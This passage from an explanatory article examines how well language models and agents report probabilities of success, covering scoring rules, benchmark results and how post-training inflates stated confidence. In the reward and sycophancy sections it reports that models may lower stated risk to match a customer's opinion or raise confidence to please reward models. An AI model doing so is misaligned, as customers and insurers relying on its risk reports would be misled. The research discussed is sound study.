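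*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) proposes a different standard, which requires only that users get a reliable prediction of their payoff. They may still not make the best decision, but they can at least tell when the payoff is likely to be poor.

Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the thresholds at which people act, so it can make reports look more or less harmful than they are. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example where it overstates the harm. A forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 20 percentage points, but people who take an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% lose nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do on any day.

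Hu and Wu also prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss from miscalibration in the worst-affected decision lies between ECE² and twice the ECE. Suppose an agent has an ECE of 1 percentage point, and a customer's best and worst outcomes differ by $50,000. The worst-case loss could then be from $5 to $1,000 per migration, so the customer can't tell much from the ECE alone about how much money is at risk.

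The average can also hide a large error in a few cases. The auditor would record an ECE of 1 point if every report were off by 1 point, but also if 950 of 1,000 reports were perfect and the other 50 gave a 2% risk for migrations that fail 22% of the time. One of those 50 customers might turn down a $5,000 rehearsal because of the 2% estimate, and would then face an expected loss of $11,000.

Gopalan and Hu add that ECE is hard to estimate from samples and sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Suppose an agent reports a 6% risk of failure for each of 1,000 migrations and 60 fail, so its ECE is zero. If the software then changed each report by a different tiny amount, and the auditor grouped only identical reports, each group would contain one migration. The measured ECE would jump to about 11 points, although no customer would notice a difference. Grouping similar reports avoids the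 jump, but the result again depends on how the groups are chosen. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit the harm to any decision maker and that an auditor can estimate from a small sample.

### Splitting the Brier score

An auditor can separate the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration from the part that depends on discrimination. Take all the migrations that received the same report f, and let o be the fraction of them that failed. By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, their average score is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all the groups gives

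Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

where ō is the overall failure rate. The average of (f − o)² is a penalty for miscalibration. The average of (o − ō)² is a credit for discrimination, which grows as the groups' failure rates move further from the overall rate. The last term depends only on how often migrations fail, so the agent can't influence it through its reports.

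Suppose 750 of the hosting firm's 1,000 migrations are routine and fail 2% of the time, while the other 250 are difficult and fail 18% of the time. That makes 15 + 45 = 60 failures, or 6% overall, and the last term is 0.0564. The table compares four ways of reporting.

| Reports | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every migration | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0580 | 20 |
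| 6% for every migration | 0 | 0 | 0.0564 | 60 |
| 0.67% if routine, 6% if difficult | 0.0037 | 0.0048 | 0.0553 | 20 |
| 2% if routine, 18% if difficult | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0516 | 60 |

The reports of 0.67% and 6% are only a third of the true probabilities, yet they get a better Brier score than a flat 6% and a better logarithmic score too (0.219 against 0.227). An insurer that chose its agent by either score could end up with premiums that cover only a third of its losses. A good total score is not enough for pricing, so the auditor should publish the calibration penalty separately. As with Ben's payment forecasts, the fault is easy to correct once the insurer knows about it, here by tripling every report.

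The four Brier scores are close because most of each score comes from the term the agent can't influence. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't compare the scores of agents that did different work. An honest agent would score about 0.01 if every migration carried a 1% risk and about 0.13 if every migration carried a 15% risk. Meteorologists deal with this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast, such as the average rate. By that measure, the reports of 2% and 18% are 8.5% better than a flat 6%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that these "skill scores" are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, at least, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

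The flat 6% has the same weakness as Ana's 20% for every payment, and Brier warned in 1950 that calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. A customer with a difficult migration who reads 6% would turn down a $5,000 rehearsal and face an expected loss of $9,000. The "no regrets" guarantee still holds, because it covers only people who know nothing beyond the report, and only on average. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires reports to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups as well as overall. A flat 6% would fail this standard if the hosting firm included difficult migrations as one of the groups.

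An insurer pricing single migrations would also do badly with the flat rate. Suppose it covers the whole $50,000 and charges only the expected loss. At 6%, every customer pays $3,000, and if all 1,000 buy, the premiums match the losses. But customers with routine migrations expect to lose only $1,000, and those who know this have little reason to pay three times as much. If only the 250 customers with difficult migrations buy, the insurer collects $750,000 and pays out about $2.25 million. With reports of 2% and 18%, it could charge $1,000 for a routine migration and $9,000 for a difficult one, and cover its losses whichever customers bought.

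## Getting a probability from the model, and how accurate it is

An insurer could price each migration job separately if the agent could report a risk of 2% for routine ones and 18% for difficult ones. The five common ways to get a probability from a language model differ in cost and can give quite different numbers for the same job.

### Five ways to get the number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B, without extra computation. But *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers often have no access to these probabilities for the leading commercial models. Even when customers have access, token probabilities work poorly for a database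 migration. An agent can write the same correct command in dozens of ways, so each version may have a low probability. A command with a high probability may also be wrong for the database in question.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to write a number next to its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. However, the number is text that the model has learned to write. It could reflect an internal estimate, or it could just be the kind of number that usually follows such an answer.

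One can also run the same task several times and count how often the results match. With three extra runs, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which can't express a 2% or a 6% risk. More runs give a finer scale but take more compute. Scale AI, a company that tests models, notes that repeated sampling gave better calibration on short factual questions but is "prohibitively expensive" on hard reasoning problems. More runs also don't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If the hosting firm's agent always misreads the same date format, the results of several trial migrations will match even though they are all wrong.

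In self-review, the model receives its finished answer in a second call and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. This adds only one call, but whatever caused an error in the answer may also cause the model to miss it when checking. A more demanding version uses a separate assessor, often another copy of the same model, which has to look for faults in the work before it gives a probability. This inspection takes longer than self-review.

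*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on the same 99 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each gave an answer with a confidence, reviewed the answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. For comparison, the last row for each model in the table shows the score it would get by stating its actual overall success rate as its confidence on every question.

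| Model | Method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Verbalized confidence | 0.042 | 2.9 points | 0.956 |
| | Self-review | 0.132 | 13.3 points | 0.920 |
| | Agreement among samples | 0.057 | 6.4 points | 0.765 |
| | 91% for every question | 0.083 | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verbalized confidence | 0.049 | 4.8 points | 0.937 |
| | Self-review | 0.061 | 7.5 points | 0.959 |
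| | Agreement among samples | 0.148 | 14.4 points | 0.790 |
| | 92% for every question | 0.074 | 0 points | 0.5 |

Verbalized confidence, which takes the least compute, did well for both models. Self-review ranked the answers about as well, but DeepSeek gave its answers an average 78% chance of being right when 91% were, so its Brier score was worse than if it had given every answer 91%. Agreement ranked the answers worst because the models sometimes repeated their errors. All three extra samples matched DeepSeek's original answer in four of its nine errors, and Sonnet's in two of its eight. Averaging agreement with verbalized confidence gave no reliable improvement.

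With so few errors, the exact figures could easily change on another set of questions. They also depend on the answer key, because a right answer given with 95% confidence looks like overconfidence if the key is wrong. Automatic grading first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand, they found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right, and they dropped one disputed question about the origin of French fries.

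### How far the wording moves the number

Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and changed only the question about confidence. One version asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and another asked for the probability of being wrong. The models' stated confidence differed from the original self-review by between 4.3 and 8.4 percentage points on average. The new wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. No wording was best for both models. Asking for the probability of being right improved DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

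For the hosting firm, a 4-point shift would turn a 2% risk into a 6% risk. The shifts may be smaller for work that the model considers nearly certain to succeed. Even so, a risk report should also record the exact question that produced the probability. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a monthly change came from the migrations or the prompt.

### Short questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested more models on a wider range of questions. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, contains 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups. Some require picturing how objects move, some require precise arithmetic, and some ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three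 times and gave a probability of being right each time.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would expect to score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A model that is usually right can easily beat the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its question-by-question estimates improved on that by about 28%. The benchmark's one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the tester's estimates cut the score by about half. This suggests that the human was much better than Gemini at recognizing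 which of their answers were doubtful, though the evidence comes from a single person. The benchmark's design gave both some help, since anyone can see that the kiosk question calls for a guess.

The better models tended to be too cautious on the unknowable questions, stating 25% even though they guessed right more often than that. Within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning helped up to a point, with Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Some models refused to quote copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a 25% guess, so the scores partly reflect the companies' copyright policies. One researcher wrote all the questions. The companies have since replaced most of the models.

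Results on harder questions are much worse. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and each model must state its confidence in every answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. This error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. In late November 2026, the top model got 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points.

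The second and third models on the list had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points, a difference that a client comparing accuracy alone would miss. At that accuracy, a model that claimed to be certain of every answer would have an error of about 54 points, so the third model's stated confidence was barely more useful than a claim of certainty. Scale Labs gives no calibration error for the fourth model, Sonnet 5.5, the newest entry near the top.

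Calibration on one set of questions is a poor guide to calibration on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in every part of ConfidenceBench, but the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that it had a calibration error of 46 points and an accuracy of 34% on that exam. This is partly because the exam's organizers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which favors questions where a wrong answer looks right. A customer's ordinary work would not be filtered this way. The answer key also contains mistakes, and the organizers have released a version that they keep correcting.

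Even so, the exam is one of the few tests that let outsiders compare calibration across many models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* (2025) lists miscalibration on the exam as one of the six tests in the center's index of model risk, along with others such as resistance to jailbreaking. The index gives calibration more weight than most developers do in their own release documents.

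### Questions that require searching through documents

In professional work, the answer to a question is often spread over several files. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions that each required linking two to five facts. Each model went through the questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than those in ConfidenceBench, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

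Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. It therefore reported an average error risk of 1.5% when the actual error rate was 17.1%, so an insurer who based premiums on its reports would collect less than a tenth of the expected losses. Nearly all of its confidence figures were the same, so they gave little help in deciding which answers to check.

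Fable 5 did better. It gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. But only 65% of the 20 answers it gave a confidence of 80% to 89% were right. With the full folder, its most confident answers were right 88.9% of the time, at an average stated confidence of 93.5%. Adding irrelevant documents roughly doubled the failure rate among its most confident answers, from 5.2% to 11.1%, while its stated risk rose by only 1 percentage point.

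Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about 50% when Sánchez revised the grading, because the original grader had rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The other figures here use the original grading and probably overstate the models' errors. Sánchez also works for a company in this field, wrote the tasks and reviewed the grading alone, and used only 41 questions. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 is large enough to take seriously, but their exact failure rates are uncertain.

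### Long tasks: writing software

A database migration is more like a programming job than a quiz. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished code, which it could not run, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

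The GPT assessors predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the agents succeeded in only 35% of the tasks. The Gemini assessors predicted 77% when the actual rate was 22%, and the Claude assessors predicted 61% when it was 27%. An insurer who relied on the GPT estimates would charge for 27 failures in every 100 tasks and pay claims on 65.

The estimates also barely distinguished good work from bad. The AUROCs were 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, all close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Estimates made before the work started, from the task description and the existing code, scored slightly higher for all three models, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but the direction is surprising because an assessor who sees the finished code has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code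 makes the assessor more confident and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The assessor raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

Estimates during the work were no better. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate of 27%. The estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so if the hosting firm stopped its agent whenever the estimate fell below some threshold, it would stop good migrations nearly as often as bad ones. Only Gemini became better at distinguishing successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

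The assessors were better calibrated when told to look for bugs before giving a probability. The ECE fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 points for Claude. In one task, the ordinary assessor gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that looked sensible but failed. The fault-finding assessor gave it 25%, after tracing what happened to the data afterward and finding that the program would still leave that data out of the result. Fault-finding assessments cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones, which is trivial next to a possible $50,000 loss.

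The benefit of the extra spending depends on the model. For GPT, the fault-finding instructions lowered the estimates by about 11 points for good solutions and 12 points for bad ones, so they did not make the assessor better at telling the two apart. A simple recalibration formula fitted to the results was more effective at correcting the overall level of the estimates, reducing the ECE to 1 point. For Claude, the instructions lowered the estimates by 8 points for good solutions and 16 points for bad ones, and for Gemini by 5 and 18 points, which suggests that these assessors found some real faults. These differences are also not statistically significant.

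Asking models from several companies is a weak safeguard. Before the work started, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those. With the fault-finding instructions, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Every combination of rater and solver was overconfident, so models favoring their own work doesn't fully explain the problem. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models' solutions, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions higher than its own.

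The tasks came from a benchmark that is hard for these models, which makes overconfidence more visible than it would be on routine jobs. Such benchmarks are known to have tests that reject sound solutions, which may account for some of the gap. All three models also have newer versions. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same tendency on easier tasks in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

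Barkan and colleagues asked agents working on longer tasks for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the Claude assessors in the later study became more doubtful. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite trends. Seeing more of the work didn't reliably improve the estimates in either study.

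### Long tasks: unsolved mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a much harder kind of work in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability and then worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, leaving 87. A solution counted as a success only if it had a computer-checked proof.

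The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9, a success rate of 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% about 0.09. However, the success rate rose with the stated probability, and the AUROC was 0.714, well above the coding assessors' results.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
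|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 75% had a success rate of 23.5%, against 7.1% for the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only a few problems could make good use of the stated probabilities when choosing among them. But no single factor would correct these probabilities, whereas multiplying by ten corrected Ben's payment forecasts. Between problems rated in the 50s and those rated in the 80s, the stated probability rises by a factor of 1.6 and the success rate by a factor of about 8. A correction would have to lower the probabilities and spread them further apart, and nine successes are too few to fit one with any confidence.

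The model's choice of problems probably made it look more overconfident. If its estimates contain some error and it keeps only the problems it rates above 50%, it will keep many that it has overrated and drop those it has underrated. Similarly, if a hosting firm accepted only the migrations its agent rated as safe, those migrations would fail more often than the agent predicted, even if the agent's errors across all migrations canceled out.

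Some of the problems were also related, and one argument settled three of them, so the 9 successes provide fewer than 9 independent pieces of evidence. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model and did not fix how much computing it could use on each problem. These limitations do not come close to explaining the difference between 54 solutions and 9.

### Why the ranking often survives when the level is wrong

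The table shows figures for short trivia questions and long tasks. The trivia figures are for verbalized confidence, the coding figures for the ordinary assessment of finished work, and the conjecture figures for estimates made in advance.

| Work | Model | Actual success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (Meyer and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 5 points | 0.94 |
| Trivia (Meyer and colleagues) | DeepSeek Flash | 91% | 3 points | 0.96 |
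| Software (Kaddour and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 42 points | 0.58 |
| Software (Kaddour and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 0.55 |
| Software (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | at least 55 points | 0.51 |
| Conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 10% | 51 points | 0.71 |

The models' stated confidence varied much less across kinds of work than their success rate did. It averaged 62% on the conjectures, between 61% and 77% on the software tasks, and about 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the financial questions, while success rates ranged from 10% to 83%. A model that is always fairly confident will look well calibrated on work it usually gets right and badly calibrated on everything else. This probably makes the models look better calibrated on trivia than they are, although AUROCs above 0.9 mean that their confidence was also usually higher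 for right answers than for wrong ones.

Slightly overestimating the chance of success at each step can lead to a large overestimate for a long task. Suppose a migration has 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the steps are independent, the migration succeeds about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 22%. An agent that can't tell 97% from 99% on a single step could therefore be wrong by almost 40 percentage points about the whole job. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a model that is well calibrated on single questions may be poorly calibrated on long tasks.

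In new work, a partial solution can also look like a complete one. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible simplification of a problem as a proof. Its highest rating, 90%, went to a conjecture that reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. The coding assessors made much the same mistake when they saw tidy code. Training after pretraining may also raise stated confidence.

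To rank two migrations by risk, an agent only has to identify which is harder, and signs of difficulty such as a large database or an unusual format are often visible before the work begins. An accurate probability also requires data on how often similar agents succeed at such work, and a model usually has no record of its own results. Ranking fails too when the signs of difficulty are hidden in the details, as in the software tasks.

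If models misjudge their chances because they lack a record of their past results, giving them one should help. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model would fail half of them, and told it the result after each contract it accepted. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts, and their profits rose. Most of the gain came from greater caution, since they barely improved at picking the right contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. After eight contracts, all of the models still overestimated their chances, putting their average chance of success above 50%.

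## How training after pretraining distorts stated confidence

Models often state about the same confidence for easy and hard tasks. Such a model may have no internal estimate of its chance of success, or it may have one that training taught it to misreport. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, but later training often rewards something else.

### Why pretraining favors calibration

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Training scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual token, so accurate probabilities give the best expected score.

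Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on a large group of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Changing the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower this loss, so it should eventually make this correction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this argument to explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

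Nakkiran and colleagues don't prove that training will find the correction, but assume that it finds corrections that are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" less likely as an answer requires an estimate, before the first word, of how likely the model is to give that answer in any phrasing. This estimate is easy to make for a question about the capital of France, but hard when the answer depends on a long calculation that the model hasn't done yet.

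Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On math problems they lost this calibration if they reasoned step by step first. An agent starting a database migration can't predict what it will have done 50 steps later. The argument is therefore no reason to expect a calibrated probability for the whole job, even from a model without post-training.

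Kalai and colleagues show that even a calibrated pretrained model must make some mistakes, because many facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration improved with size. Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. A model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, which makes probabilities less extreme, largely fixed this on three different tests. For a yes-or-no event, a temperature of 2.5 divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, which turns 98% into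 83%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two graphs of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers A, B, C and D on a set of exam questions. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right, but afterward the match was much worse. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so the loss of calibration did not come with better answers on those exams.

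Both comparisons concern token probabilities, which customers rarely see. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also measured the confidence that models state in words. It tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on exam questions, before and after post-training. The table shows averages across the six models.

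| Source of the confidence | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 6 points | 22 points |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 10 points | 29 points |
| Written percentage | 39 points | 61 points |
| Written phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 points | 50 points |

Post-training raised the error by 16 to 22 points for every method. But the written percentages were already poor in the pretrained models, so post-training can't be the only cause. A model can predict text well without being able to put its own probabilities into words. The last three rows also exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because the models had to rate all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, not just the one they would choose.

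An older study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), found the opposite ranking of methods. GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT were substantially better calibrated in the probabilities they wrote out than in their token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment. That study used different models and questions, so neither ranking is safe to assume for a new model. A developer who shows that token probabilities are calibrated has not shown that written estimates are, such as the 2% in the agent's report to the hosting firm's customer.

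### Rewards for sounding sure and for agreeing

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which is a model of people's preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. A model trained on such rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence.

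Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. Ordinary RLHF, with no requests for a confidence score, lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, probably because accuracy usually rose while stated confidence was already high. In another version, they requested a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and used the same kind of reward model to grade the responses. This raised the ECE above its pre-RLHF level in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, but the ECE rose from 20.8 to 22.2 points and the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, almost to chance. The harm thus appeared mainly when the biased reward model graded the confidence score itself. The study tested reward models, not the people whose choices those models imitate, so it doesn't show how far human raters share the bias.

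Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them, which can make it sycophantic. If a customer says that the migration looks safe, a sycophantic agent might lower its stated risk to match. Sahoo tested for lasting damage to calibration by training Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and earned up to another half point for confident language. After training, its ECE on 1,000 exam questions was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

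Sahoo suggests that the training was too brief, since the model had often corrected the planted answers beforehand. After rescaling, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 4.2 points, against 3.7 for a model trained on correct answers. Sahoo attributes the gap to damage that rescaling can't undo, but the original model's ECE after rescaling was 6.0, worse than either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy ruins calibration in general. It also measured token probabilities on ordinary exam questions, so it can't show how much a model changes its written estimate after a customer gives an opinion.

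### Rewards for being right

Newer models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as math and programming. A correct result typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. This rewards a model for giving correct answers rather than pleasing ones, but not for keeping its probabilities accurate.

Suppose that on a certain kind of problem, method A is right 60% of the time and method B the other 40%. If the model uses A with probability q, its expected reward is

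0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The reward is highest at q = 1. A model that uses A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that always uses A earns 0.60. The logarithmic score in pretraining would have led the model to use A 60% of the time. The new reward is linear in q, like the improper penalty discussed earlier, so it also pushes probabilities to the extreme. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the best solution puts all the probability on a single correct response unless the training includes something to preserve variety. On a new problem, the model may concentrate its probability just as heavily on a wrong response.

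In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, training on math problems raised average confidence on a separate set of competition problems from about 88% to more than 98%. A version of expected calibration error that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points, even though the model got better at math. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training, which increased it by about a sixth. The standard deviation of the model's confidence also fell from about 8 points to 3, so an insurer would see nearly the same confidence figure for every problem.

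Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests that developers compete on. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. An agent that is 30% sure of its solution to each of 100 software problems can expect 30 points if it submits them all, and none if it answers "I don't know" each time. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a decent answer with invented facts.

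They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

A mistake loses 1 point under a 50% target and 9 points under a 90% target. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) At the 90% target, the agent that is 30% sure would lose 600 points on average by submitting all 100 solutions. Anthropic's factual test for Opus 5 subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a 50% target. However, a model can only act on a target if the instructions mention it.

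Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't report training the same model under both kinds of scoring. Their argument also explains guessing better than it explains false probabilities. An agent could submit a doubtful solution and honestly give it a 30% chance of success, and an ordinary benchmark wouldn't score that estimate. The more direct worry for the hosting firm is that an agent trained to always submit something will finish a migration it should have stopped.

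### More trust in its own answers

Chat models learn a format that marks text as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models the same answer under each label and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was marked as their own. The difference averaged 16 points when measured by the probability the models assigned to "true", 18 points for written percentages and 27 for written phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

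The model was more confident in answers presented as its own than in those presented as the user's, which is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. But in the main experiment, the model often hadn't chosen the answer, because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as its own. Its confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

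The effect varied widely. For written percentages on the exam questions, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The experiment compares two ways of presenting an answer to a post-trained model, so it doesn't prove that post-training created the bias. Whatever the cause, an agent that rates its own migration plan is in the position that produces the higher confidence, so it will tend to state a lower risk.

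### Shifted scales and lost information

Whether anyone can correct a distorted risk estimate depends on how training distorted it. In the earlier example, routine migrations fail 2% of the time and difficult ones 18%. Post-training could make one agent's estimates more extreme by squaring the odds, and teach another agent to report 2% for every migration.

| Agent | Reports for routine migrations | Reports for difficult migrations | Best possible after rescaling |
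|---|---|---|---|
| Odds squared | 0.04% | 4.6% | 2% and 18% |
| Same number every time | 2% | 2% | 6% and 6% |

The agent with squared odds predicts about 12 failures in 1,000 migrations when 60 occur, which is further off than the other agent's prediction of 20. Yet rescaling its reports with a temperature of 2 corrects them completely, because they still distinguish between the two kinds of migration. The other agent's reports can't be corrected because, like Ana's flat 20%, they don't preserve that distinction.

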